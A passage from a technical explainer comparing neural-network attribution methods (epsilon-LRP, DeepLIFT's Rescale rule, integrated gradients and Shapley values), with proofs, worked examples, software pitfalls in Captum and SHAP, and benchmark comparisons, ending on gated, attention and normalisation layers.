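rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ) × a(zⱼ) × Dⱼ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × [a(zⱼ)/zⱼ] × Dⱼ

The last sum is the chain rule with a(z)/z in place of each nonlinearity's slope, so it equals Dᵢ. Repeating this step for each earlier layer leads back to the input features, where aᵢ is xᵢ.

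The equality no longer holds when ε is larger. With ε = 0.1, the LRP attributions on the two-neuron network shrink from (2, 2) to about (1.73, 1.90). The attribution to x₁ shrinks more because its path passes through two denominators.

### The proof for the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT combines its multipliers as the chain rule combines slopes, so proving Proposition 2 only requires comparing each multiplier with the corresponding factor in the modified gradient. Both equal the weight for a linear step, and both equal the g(z) of the Rescale rule for a nonlinearity with one input.

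The same notation gives a short proof of completeness. Let mⱼ be the multiplier from neuron j's activation to the output, and suppose that in one layer the products mⱼΔaⱼ add up to the output's change Δf. In the layer below,

Σᵢ mᵢΔaᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼmⱼΔaᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼmⱼΔzⱼ = Σⱼ mⱼΔaⱼ = Δf

The second equality holds because the bias is the same in both runs and cancels, so Δzⱼ is the weighted sum of the changes Δaᵢ. In LRP the bias stays in the denominator, and on ReLU networks this accounts for every difference between LRP and the Rescale rule with a zero baseline.

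### On ReLU networks, LRP is gradient times input

For a ReLU, a(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, which is the same as its slope. On a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, epsilon-LRP therefore equals gradient times input as ε goes to zero, which is the first part of Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 3. This holds even though Bach and colleagues contrasted LRP with methods based on derivatives and considered it more general, since it doesn't require smooth neurons.

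Two earlier papers had already proved this. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) traces relevance through two consecutive layers. The activation of the neuron in the middle appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels and leaves a product of weights. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) uses induction and also covers max pooling, which outputs the largest of several activations. LRP sends all the relevance to the largest activation, just as backpropagation sends all the gradient there.

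*Not Just A Black Box* states the result for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad. The result holds only when a(z)/z equals a'(z), as it does for the ReLU, Leaky ReLU and any other function made of two straight lines that meet at the origin. For a ReLU capped at 1, a(z)/z is 1/2 at z = 2, but a'(z) is 0.

The starting relevance also has to equal the output whose gradient is taken. For example, a class might have a raw score of 3 and a probability of 0.9. If LRP starts with the probability but passes it back from the score, every attribution is 0.3 times its gradient-times-input value, and the ranking of features stays the same.

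LRP on a ReLU network therefore has the weaknesses of gradient times input. Kindermans and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to MNIST digits and inspected the attributions of a network with 200 hidden ReLUs. The LRP maps were crisp on clean digits, partly because the background pixels were zero, but got worse as the noise increased. The gradient maps stayed fairly stable. *Not Just A Black Box* describes a network trained to detect whether two short DNA patterns occur together. In the sequence shown, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient times input, and therefore LRP, missed one. Both comparisons rely on visual inspection, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

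### Biases in the denominator

The equality with gradient times input depends on LRP including the bias in the denominator zⱼ. The inputs' shares then don't add up to the neuron's whole relevance, because the bias also gets a share. Bach and colleagues calculate that the inputs together receive rⱼ × (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ).

At (2, 2), the second neuron of the two-neuron network has relevance 2 and pre-activation 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. It passes 1 to h, 2 to x₂ and −1 to its bias. The first neuron, whose output is h, then has relevance 1 and passes 2 to x₁ and −1 to its bias. In total, the features receive 4 and the biases −2. Kindermans and colleagues treat each bias as a constant input, so their version of LRP gives the same terms as the full-gradient method of Srinivas and Fleuret.

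Leaving the bias out of the denominator instead would give all the relevance to the inputs. The second neuron's inputs contribute 1 and 2, so h receives a third of the relevance and x₂ two thirds. The attributions become (2/3, 4/3), the same as for the Rescale rule.

The match follows from the formulas. Without the bias in the denominator, LRP's replacement slope is a(z)/(z − b). If every neuron outputs 0 when the network's input is zero, then each neuron's baseline pre-activation is just its bias b, and the Rescale multiplier is (a(z) − 0)/(z − b). For ReLU neurons this happens whenever no bias is positive. (A linear output neuron must have a bias of zero.)

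Bach and colleagues also mention redistributing the bias's share among the inputs. Dividing it equally gives (1/2, 3/2) at (2, 2), which happens to match the Shapley values. At (1.5, 2), however, it gives (0, 1.5), while the Shapley values are (0.25, 1.25). Whether LRP can substitute for another method therefore depends on how the software treats biases, even on a ReLU network.

### When LRP equals the Rescale rule

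The second part of Proposition 3 covers networks with no biases and with nonlinearities for which a(0) = 0, such as ReLU and tanh. A zero input to such a network makes every pre-activation and activation zero. With a zero baseline, the Rescale multiplier is then (a(z) − 0)/(z − 0), or a(z)/z, so epsilon-LRP gives the same attributions as the Rescale rule and, like the Rescale rule, satisfies completeness.

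*Not Just A Black Box* describes LRP and DeepLIFT as giving similar results whenever all baseline activations are zero. That condition is not sufficient when LRP's denominator includes the bias. The two-neuron network has zero activations at its baseline, but its pre-activations there are −1, and LRP gives (2, 2) while DeepLIFT gives (2/3, 4/3).

On a ReLU network without biases, LRP and the Rescale rule also equal gradient times input and IG. With tanh, gradient times input no longer matches the other three. For f = tanh(x) at x = 2, LRP, the Rescale rule and IG all give 0.96, the change in the output. Gradient times input gives 0.14 because the curve is nearly flat there.

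### Why sigmoids break LRP

Bach and colleagues justified their rule for ReLU and tanh, which both output 0 at z = 0. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 there, so the magnitude of a(z)/z grows without limit as z approaches 0. The ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, while the true slope is about 0.25 at both points. A tiny change in the neuron's input can therefore reverse the sign of all the relevance that passes through the neuron.

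The softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of the ReLU and has the same problem. The table below compares the slope, the LRP ratio and the Rescale multiplier for a baseline pre-activation of z' = 0.

| Nonlinearity | z | Slope | LRP ratio | Rescale multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 50.25 | 0.25 |
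| Softplus | 0.01 | 0.50 | 69.82 | 0.50 |
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sigmoid | 2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Softplus | 2 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.72 |

Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed their Sensitivity-n test on MNIST when the network used sigmoid or softplus. They trained two kinds of network with each of these four nonlinearities, and all eight networks classified between 97.9 and 99.1 per cent of the test images correctly, so poor training can't explain the failure. They suspected that very large ratios concentrate the attributions on a few features, which fits the numbers in the table.

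The stabiliser ε reduces the ratio near z = 0, but the ratio can still be large. With ε = 0.01, the sigmoid's ratio at z = 0.01 is about 25. A much larger ε absorbs most of the relevance before it reaches the features.

Replacing each sigmoid with a tanh can remove the problem. A sigmoid equals (1 + tanh(z/2))/2, so one can adjust the weights and biases to keep the network's outputs unchanged. LRP's ratios then stay bounded, and its attributions change even though the network computes the same function.

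### Running the Rescale rule in software

Machine-learning software already performs backpropagation, and it lets users replace the backward function of an operation. The Rescale rule then takes five steps:

1. Run the network on the baseline x' and store the input and output of every nonlinearity.
2. Run it on x and store the same numbers.
3. Override each nonlinearity's backward function so that it multiplies the incoming number by Δoutput/Δinput. Leave the linear layers alone.
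4. Run one backward pass from the output, and multiply each feature's result by xᵢ − x'ᵢ.
5. Check that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x').

Epsilon-LRP skips the baseline run, uses a(z)/z in the override and multiplies the resulting gradient by xᵢ. The stabiliser added to the denominator z must have the same sign as z, since adding 0.01 to a pre-activation of −0.01 would give zero. The check in step 5 works for LRP only if the biases receive no relevance or the user adds their shares to the total.

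Captum implements this procedure but puts the input and the baseline in one batch, so it needs only one forward pass. According to Captum's *DeepLift* documentation, the default baseline is zero, and Captum can return the error from step 5. It supports the Rescale rule but not RevealCancel.

The main risk is that the software doesn't override an operation. Backpropagation then uses that operation's ordinary slope, so completeness can fail without an error message. According to Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix*, the library overrides only a small set of nonlinearities. The source code lists ReLU, Leaky ReLU, ELU, SELU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh, softplus, softmax and max pooling.

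Overrides attached to a network's layers also miss operations written as plain function calls, such as an exponential. Captum's newer code intercepts many of these and has rules for products and matrix multiplication. It handles squares but not cubes. For f = x³ with x going from 0 to 2, it would use the ordinary slope at 2, which is 12, and attribute 24 to x. The output changes by only 8, and step 5 detects this mismatch.

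Captum stops with an error if it detects that a network uses the same nonlinearity module twice, since the second use would overwrite the stored values. It also can't override the gradients of the sigmoids and tanhs inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers, so users have to build those layers from separate parts. PyHealth, a library for medical data, overrides the gradients only of nonlinearities that act on one number at a time and uses ordinary gradients for everything else.

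SHAP's DeepExplainer runs a variant of DeepLIFT against many background examples and averages the results. Its attributions should add up to f(x) minus the average output over those examples, so step 5 has to use that average. According to the documentation in an older copy of SHAP, 100 background examples give a good estimate of the average and 1,000 give a very good one. If DeepExplainer's attributions differ from those of a Captum run with a zero baseline, the difference in baselines may be the only cause.

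### Max pooling

Average pooling is linear and needs no override. Max pooling has several inputs, so the Rescale rule doesn't apply to it directly. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues left open how best to handle it and avoided pooling in their MNIST network. Ancona and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient for max pooling, as DeepLIFT's public code did at the time.

The ordinary gradient can break completeness. Suppose a max-pooling unit has baseline inputs (0, 1) and actual inputs (3, 2). Its output rises from 1 to 3, a change of 2. The gradient gives the first input a multiplier of 1, and that input rose by 3, so its contribution is 3 instead of 2. *Not Just A Black Box* had proposed a multiplier of Δoutput/Δinput for the largest input, which here is 2/3 and gives the correct contribution of 2. But if the baseline inputs are (3, 5) and the actual inputs are (3, 2), the output falls from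 5 to 3 while the largest actual input hasn't changed from its baseline, so this rule divides by zero.

Captum avoids both problems. If the maximum rises, the code assigns the whole change to the input that is largest now, and if it falls, to the input that was largest at the baseline. In the second example, the second input fell by 3 and receives the whole change of −2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The chosen input always moves in the same direction as the maximum, and at least as far, so the denominator isn't zero when the output has changed. The rule satisfies completeness, but it gives all the credit to one input even when several may have mattered.

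Errors in this code can be hard to notice. According to a bug report on Captum's GitHub page, a change between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0 made the pooling function use only the first part of a gradient.

### Near-zero denominators

The Rescale multiplier is also undefined when a neuron's pre-activation is the same in both runs. Captum uses the ordinary slope when the difference is below 10⁻¹⁰, a threshold that users can change and that the documentation advises adjusting to the model's numerical precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, adjacent numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so for pre-activations of that size, the default threshold is met only when the two values are exactly equal. If they differ slightly, rounding can turn a sigmoid's slope of about 0.2 near z = 1 into a multiplier of 0 or 0.5.

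This matters when large changes in a neuron's inputs cancel. For example, if f = sigmoid(x₁ − x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (5, 5), then the pre-activation is 0 in both runs. Captum therefore uses the sigmoid's slope there, 0.25, and the attributions are (1.25, −1.25). Any other multiplier m would give (5m, −5m), which also sums to the correct total of 0, so the check in step 5 can't detect a wrong multiplier here.

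## When DeepLIFT's Rescale rule can replace integrated gradients

On the two-neuron network, the Rescale rule gave (2/3, 4/3) and IG gave (1, 1). People often use the Rescale rule in place of IG because it takes much less computation. This is safe on networks with a single layer of nonlinearities, where the two methods give the same attributions. In deeper networks the attributions usually differ, by an amount that depends on the model and the input.

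### One neuron and one hidden layer

Take a single neuron, f = a(z), with z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. As α goes from 0 to 1, every feature moves from its baseline value to its input value at a constant rate. The pre-activation z is a weighted sum of the features, so it also moves at a constant rate, from z' to its value at the input. The partial derivative with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ × a'(z) at each point, which gives

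IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × wᵢ × ∫₀¹ a'(z' + α(z − z')) dα

The integral is the average slope of the nonlinearity between z' and z. The average slope of a curve between two points is its rise divided by its run:

∫₀¹ a'(z' + α(z − z')) dα = (a(z) − a(z')) / (z − z')

The right-hand side is the Rescale multiplier, so the two methods give the same attributions. If z equals z', the pre-activation doesn't change, and both methods use the ordinary derivative a'(z). For sigmoid(x₁ − x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 5), IG and Captum's DeepLIFT therefore both give (1.25, −1.25).

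The equality extends to a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, f = v₁a(z₁) + … + v_m a(z_m) + c. Differentiation and integration are linear, so IG for f is the sum of the IG attributions for the separate neurons, each multiplied by its vⱼ. The Rescale rule combines the neurons' contributions in the same way. The layer can have any number of neurons, and they can use different nonlinearities.

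The Rescale rule can match IG when a model's output layer is linear but differ from it once a sigmoid is applied. Suppose the raw score of a model is ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2). Both methods give attributions of (1, 2). If the user explains the probability instead, by applying a sigmoid to the score, IG gives about (0.11, 0.34) and the Rescale rule about (0.15, 0.30). They differ because the sigmoid is a second nonlinearity on the path from x₁ to the output.

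Rescale and integrated gradients also agree exactly on deeper networks if each path from a feature to the output crosses at most one nonlinearity whose slope changes along the line between baseline and input. Everything below that nonlinearity is linear along the line, so its pre-activation changes at a constant rate and its average slope equals the Rescale multiplier. Everything above it only multiplies that slope by a constant.

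The two-neuron network meets this condition if the baseline is (0, 1.5) instead of (0, 0). The second neuron is then on throughout, and only the first switches. Both methods give attributions of (1, 0.5), which sum to 1.5, the output's rise from 0.5 to 2. In a ReLU network without biases and with a zero baseline, the slopes never change, which is why the methods agreed there too.

The Rescale rule and integrated gradients also agree in a network of any depth if only one feature differs from its baseline value. Both assign zero to the unchanged features, so by completeness both must assign the whole change in output to the feature that changed.

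### Integrated gradients, one layer at a time

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves that the Rescale rule is IG applied layer by layer. If we treat the activations in the layer below a neuron as its input features, IG along the straight line from their baseline values to their actual values divides the neuron's change among them exactly as the Rescale rule does. The proof is the one-neuron argument above.

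The theorem covers one layer at a time, so it doesn't make the two methods equal on a whole network. When IG moves the input along a straight line, the hidden activations generally follow a curve. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, worked out how IG treats a hidden neuron. If h(α) is the neuron's activation when the input is at point α on the line, the neuron's contribution is

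∫₀¹ ∂f/∂h × dh/dα dα

They proved that this equals total conductance, an existing measure of a hidden neuron's importance. The formula weights the slope ∂f/∂h by how fast the neuron's activation is changing at each point on the path. The Rescale rule uses only the activation's starting and ending values, in effect treating the change between them as steady.

### Two errors in the two-neuron network

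On the line from baseline (0, 0) to input (2, 2), the first neuron's activation h stays at 0 for the first half and then rises to 1. The Rescale rule in effect moves h steadily from 0 to 1 while x₂ moves from 0 to 2. At a fraction α of the way along the line, the second neuron's pre-activation would then be α + 2α − 1 = 3α − 1, which is positive for the last two thirds of the line, so the multiplier is 2/3. In the real network, this pre-activation is positive only for the last half, so the average slope is 1/2.

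The input x₂ passes only through the second neuron, so this error accounts for the whole difference between its two attributions. The Rescale rule gives 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 and IG gives 2 × 1/2 = 1.

For x₁, which passes through both neurons, the Rescale rule also introduces an error by multiplying averages. Both neurons switch on at α = 1/2, so each slope is 0 before that point and 1 after it, and so is their product. The product therefore averages 1/2, but multiplying the two slopes' averages gives 1/4. The average of the product equals the product of the averages only if the slopes are uncorrelated along the line, and here they rise together.

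| Calculation for x₁ | Combined slope | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the product of the slopes (IG) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average each slope over the line, then multiply | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Use the Rescale multipliers | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 2/3 |

Multiplying averages lowers the attribution from 1 to 1/2, and assuming steady movement raises it again to 2/3. In a chain of neurons with a single feature, the two errors cancel completely, because the intermediate change drops out:

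(Δh/Δx) × (Δy/Δh) = Δy/Δx

With several features, the errors can't all cancel, because the Rescale rule applies one multiplier to all of a neuron's inputs. In the two-neuron network, h changes only while the second neuron is on, so the slope for h is 1. The feature x₂ changes steadily, and half of its change happens while the neuron is off, so its average slope is 1/2. The Rescale rule uses 2/3 for both, which is the average of 1 and 1/2 weighted by the amounts h and x₂ add to the pre-activation (1 and 2). The total is correct, but compared with IG, x₂ gets too much credit and x₁ too little.

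The same averaging can give credit to a feature that has no effect anywhere on the line. Let u = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and f = ReLU(1 + u − 2x₂), again with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2). The outer neuron switches off at α = 1/4, before u starts to change at α = 1/2, so the IG attributions are (0, −1). The Rescale multipliers are 1/2 for the inner neuron and 1/3 for the outer one, which gives attributions of (1/3, −4/3). Both pairs sum to −1, so both pass a completeness check.

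### Different scores for the same function

Two networks can compute the same function with different arrangements of neurons. IG gives both the same attributions, because it uses only the derivatives of the function. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance, and an appendix to their paper shows that DeepLIFT lacks it. The example has two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

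g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the ReLU on x₁. This changes the outer ReLU's input only when x₁ is below 1, where the outer ReLU outputs 0 in both networks. The two networks therefore always give the same output.

At the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both networks output 1, and IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The Rescale rule gives different results:

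- In f, the two inner ReLUs have a multiplier of 1. The outer pre-activation goes from −1 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, so the outer multiplier is 1/2. The attributions are (1.5, −0.5), the same as for IG.
- In g, the ReLU on x₁ − 1 goes from 0 to 2 while its input goes from −1 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer pre-activation goes from 0 to 1, so the outer multiplier is 1. The attributions are (2, −1).

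In g, the outer pre-activation first falls from 0 to −1/3 and then rises to 1. The outer neuron is off for the first half of the line, but the Rescale rule uses only the endpoints and so treats the neuron as on for the whole line.

Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule doesn't hold for "discrete gradients", meaning ratios of changes. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* gives the same explanation. However, the inequality Sundararajan and colleagues print to show this has only one intermediate quantity, which cancels, so the two sides are equal. The chain rule for ratios fails only when several quantities feed into a neuron, as in their appendix.

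They worry that training could produce either implementation of a function depending on its random starting point, and they think attributions should not depend on that. Shrikumar and colleagues, who designed DeepLIFT, accept this point in their 2018 paper, writing that users may not always prefer DeepLIFT for this reason. Sarpong and Commey's survey nevertheless lists the Rescale rule as implementation invariant, which the example contradicts.

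Many changes to a network that preserve its function also leave the Rescale attributions unchanged. Merging two consecutive linear layers does so because the multipliers of linear steps are their weights. Replacing each sigmoid with an equivalent tanh, which changed LRP's attributions, doesn't change Rescale's because the ratio of output change to input change stays the same. Moving part of the calculation across a nonlinearity can change the attributions, as with f and g.

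### The claim of a limit theorem

Ancona and colleagues argue that the Rescale rule approximates IG in one step by replacing each nonlinearity's slope with an average slope. They acknowledge that the chain rule doesn't generally hold for average slopes, and they rely on experiments to claim that the approximation is usually good. Sarpong and Commey cite the section containing this argument for a proof that the two methods coincide in the limit of small input changes, for networks with only linear layers and monotone nonlinearities, but the section contains no such theorem.

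Where the gradient is continuous, the Rescale rule and IG agree in the limit of small input changes. Gradient times the change in input and the Shapley value also agree with them in that limit, so it gives no special reason to pair the Rescale rule with IG. The survey also says that the equivalence breaks for skip connections and concatenation, but these operations are linear, so the Rescale rule handles them exactly.

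The limit is little help in practice because baselines are usually far from the input, as a black image is from a photograph. It takes experiments to find out whether the Rescale rule is close enough to IG at that distance.

### The Sensitivity-n experiments

Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes to satisfying Sensitivity-n on trained networks. For each input and each set size n, from one feature to about 80 per cent of all features, they drew 100 random sets of n features. They added up the attributions in each set, replaced those features with zero and recorded the change in output. Then they computed the Pearson correlation between the sums and the changes, and averaged it over about 1,000 inputs per dataset.

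| Data | Networks | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | A fully connected and a convolutional network, each with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus | 97.9–99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | A convolutional network with ReLUs | 80.5% |
| 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs | Inception V3, a large pretrained network | 95.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | A network with one hidden layer, and an LSTM | 87.3% each |

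"Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks" (Ancona et al., 2018) reports a "very high correlation" between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and concludes that DeepLIFT is a good approximation of integrated gradients and faster to compute. The exception was the LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply activations together. The two methods agreed best on simple models.

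The test compares each method's attributions with changes in the output, not with the other method's attributions, so two methods could have similar scores at every set size and still give different attributions to individual pixels. Pearson correlation also ignores any constant factor, so it can't detect attributions that are all twice as large as they should be. On Inception V3, none of the gradient-based methods accurately predicted the signs of the effects, so similar scores there don't show that either method was right.

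The one-layer network for film reviews is a poor test of the approximation. Its 250 ReLUs are followed only by a linear step, so the Rescale rule and IG are equal for its raw score by the proof above. Ancona and colleagues attribute the agreement of all their methods on this network to its nearly linear behaviour. That explains why gradient times input also agreed, but IG and the Rescale rule would have agreed without it.

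The zero baseline also affects the image results. The researchers scaled pixels from −1 to 1, so a zero pixel is mid-grey, and "removing" a pixel from the black background of a digit makes it lighter. With a black baseline, the lines between baseline and input would cross different kinks, and the gap between the methods could be larger or smaller.

Later advice relies heavily on this experiment. The FAQ on DeepLIFT's public code page quotes the experiment's conclusion and adds that it matches the developers' own experience. Captum's *deep lift* documentation calls the two methods comparable in quality and recommends DeepLIFT for large datasets.

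Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje also tested the methods on the hidden neurons of an MNIST network. Within a layer, they reset the 10 per cent of neurons that had changed most from the baseline, then compared the resulting change in output with the change the attributions predicted. The average error in the first convolutional layer was 458 for IG and 454 for the Rescale rule. In the second, the errors were 256 and 255.

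But the gradient multiplied by the change in activation did equally well, with errors of 457 and 255, so the three methods were hard to distinguish on this test. The Rescale rule was much faster, taking 14 seconds, while IG took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 with 100, though the researchers note that better batching would speed up IG.

### Newer comparisons

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the methods on seven tabular datasets, including credit applications and hospital records. The paper uses both fully connected networks and FT-Transformers, which are transformers adapted to tabular data. The metric is infidelity, which is low when the attributions accurately predict how perturbing the input changes the output. The table gives the results for the smaller of two perturbation sizes, with gradient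 times input abbreviated as "GxI".

| Dataset | Fully connected: GxI | Rescale | IG | Transformer: GxI | Rescale | IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 12.85 | 12.01 | 12.01 | 1.085 | 1.080 | 0.996 |
| HELOC | 14.52 | 13.81 | 13.81 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.765 |
| Adult | 27.554 | 27.578 | 27.578 | 5.72 | 5.68 | 5.61 |
| German | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Titanic | 4.93 | 4.82 | 4.82 | 4.21 | 4.20 | 4.17 |
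| MIMIC-IV | 2.33 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 6.35 | 5.90 | 6.40 |
| Covertype | 625.75 | 616.11 | 618.00 | 44.47 | 44.33 | 44.17 |

On the fully connected networks, the scores for the Rescale rule and IG differ by less than half a per cent, and on five of the seven datasets they are identical to the precision shown. Gradient times input has a visibly different score on most of these datasets, so the measure can distinguish methods. These results are better evidence for replacing IG with the Rescale rule than the test on hidden neurons is.

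On the transformers, the Rescale rule's infidelity is 8 per cent higher than IG's on COMPAS and 8 per cent lower on MIMIC-IV, with gaps of about 2 per cent or less on the other datasets. On COMPAS and HELOC, it is almost the same as the infidelity of gradient times input. One likely reason is that DeepLIFT software uses ordinary gradients for operations it doesn't override, and transformers contain many of these. The MIMIC-IV result shows that differing from IG doesn't always make the Rescale rule worse at predicting the model's behaviour.

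*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports larger gaps in an image benchmark. In the pointing game, which checks whether the highest attribution falls on the labelled object, the Rescale rule scored 0.727. IG with 100 steps and a black baseline scored 0.635, with an uncertainty range of 0.596 to 0.676. The Rescale rule also did better on several tests that remove pixels and slightly worse on stability under small changes to the input. The table doesn't state which baseline DeepLIFT used, so a different baseline could account for part of the gap.

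IG did better than DeepLIFT on text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared the methods on four datasets, using IG with a zero baseline and 300 steps. It measured how much the prediction changes without the words a method ranks highest, and how well those words alone preserve the prediction. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, a relative of IG that uses random sampling, did worst on both measures in all four datasets. DeepLIFT took about 0.05 seconds per text, roughly a tenth of IG's time.

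Agreement can also depend on how finely a user reads the attributions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP on a model that uses many channels of physiological data. The two methods' importance rankings of whole channels had a rank correlation of 0.93. Their attributions could still differ on which moments within a channel mattered, mainly in channels that both methods ranked as unimportant. A user could therefore accept either method here to identify which sensors matter, but would have less assurance when using one to identify a particular moment in a recording.

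These results don't automatically carry over to newer architectures, where "DeepLIFT" may mean different rules. For VMamba, an image model, *MambaLIFT* (2026) keeps DeepLIFT's comparison with a reference but uses its own rules to pass contributions backward.

### Checking the substitution on a sample

The gap between the two methods depends on the network, the baseline and the input, so the most reliable test is to run both on a sample of the inputs to be explained. For 200 inputs with 300 steps each, integrated gradients requires 60,000 gradient evaluations. If the methods agree on this sample, the Rescale rule can explain the remaining inputs with one backward pass each.

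The IG and DeepLIFT runs need the same baseline and the same output, preferably the raw score. Checking both runs for completeness before comparing them helps the user avoid mistaking the effect of too few IG steps, or of an operation that the DeepLIFT software doesn't override, for real disagreement between the methods.

If both sums are right, the next step is to compare how the methods rank the features. A rank correlation over all features can be misleading when thousands of them have attributions near zero, since their order is mostly noise. It also helps to check how many of the top ten or twenty features the two methods share, and whether both methods give those features attributions of the same sign.

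Matching ranks are enough if the goal is only to find the most important features. Someone who uses the values themselves, for example to report that a feature accounts for a third of a risk score, also needs to compare their sizes. One simple measure is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of attributions, divided by the sum of the absolute IG values. For the two-neuron network this is (1/3 + 1/3)/2, or 33 per cent, even though each method's attributions add up to the correct total.

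The sample should cover the kinds of input that matter, including rare classes and cases near a decision boundary, because an average can hide disagreement between the methods within a group. If the methods differ on a group by more than the user can tolerate, the user should use IG for that group or for the whole model.

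## Networks that multiply activations: gates, attention and normalisation

The Rescale rule and epsilon-LRP replace slopes in networks whose neurons apply a nonlinearity to a weighted sum of their inputs. Many networks also multiply one activation by another. An LSTM, which processes text one word at a time, multiplies its memory by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the text. A transformer, the design behind most language models, gives each token (a word or part of a word) an average of vectors from other tokens, weighted by attention weights. It computes both the vectors and the attention weights from the input, so the average is a sum of products of activations.

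The derivative of a product ab with respect to a is b, which is neither a trained weight nor the slope of a nonlinearity with one input, so replacing slopes doesn't change it. The path formula of Ancona and colleagues excludes such products for this reason. IG and the Shapley value don't need this restriction, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

### A product counted twice

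Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function

f = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂)

With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 1), the first factor, a, and the second, b, both rise from 0 to 1, and so does the output. The Rescale multiplier is 1/2 for the first ReLU, whose pre-activation goes from −1 to 1, and 1 for the second. If the product keeps its ordinary gradient, its slope is b = 1 for the first factor and a = 1 for the second. The attributions are then 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 for x₂, which sum to 2, twice the change in the output.

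For any product, the ordinary gradient gives a total of bΔa + aΔb, which exceeds the true change by Δa × Δb. The error is zero if either factor, such as a gate, has the same value in both runs.

IG satisfies completeness here but divides the output unequally. On the line (2α, α), a stays at 0 until α = 1/2 and then rises to 1. During that rise, b goes from 1/2 to 1 and averages 3/4, so x₁ gets 3/4. The factor a averages 1/4 over the whole line, so x₂ gets 1/4. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because neither feature changes the output without the other.

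The exception in Ancona and colleagues' Sensitivity-n tests was an LSTM trained on film reviews. It has 64 units and reads up to 500 words, each represented by 32 numbers. DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful attributions for it, which they blame on the network's multiplicative interactions. They advise against using this version of DeepLIFT on networks with such interactions. An LSTM multiplies its memory by new gate values at every word, so errors from these products can build up over a long review.

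### The half-and-half rule

The failure comes from using each factor's final value as the slope for the other. Using the mean of its two values instead restores completeness:

ab − a'b' = Δa × (b' + b)/2 + Δb × (a' + a)/2

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the equality. The two terms are also the Shapley values of the product. If a switches first, it adds Δa × b', and if it switches second, it adds Δa × b, so its average contribution is Δa × (b' + b)/2. IG gives the same split when a and b are the input features, because each then moves from its baseline value at a constant rate.

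Shrikumar and colleagues had already derived the half-and-half rule in *Not Just A Black Box*, but Ancona and colleagues used the ordinary gradient for products, as they did for max pooling. Their LSTM result is therefore evidence against that version of DeepLIFT and does not test the half-and-half rule.

In the example, the rule gives each factor a slope of 1/2 and each feature an attribution of 1/2:

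| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rescale, ordinary gradient for the product | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rescale, half-and-half rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The repaired rule passes the completeness check but still differs from IG, because a does not rise steadily along the line.

### Why normalisation makes gradient times input sum to zero

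Transformers also rescale their activations, usually before or after each attention step. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Both add a tiny constant ε under the square root to prevent division by zero.

Apart from the effect of ε, doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so these layers are positively homogeneous of degree 0. Differentiating f(αx) = f(x) with respect to α, at α = 1, gives

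Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0

If a network normalises its whole input before doing anything else, gradient times input sums to zero, whatever the later layers do. Transformers normalise each token's vector separately, so the sum is zero for each token, even one that determines the prediction. Residual connections, which carry a copy of the vector around the layer, can make the sum nonzero.

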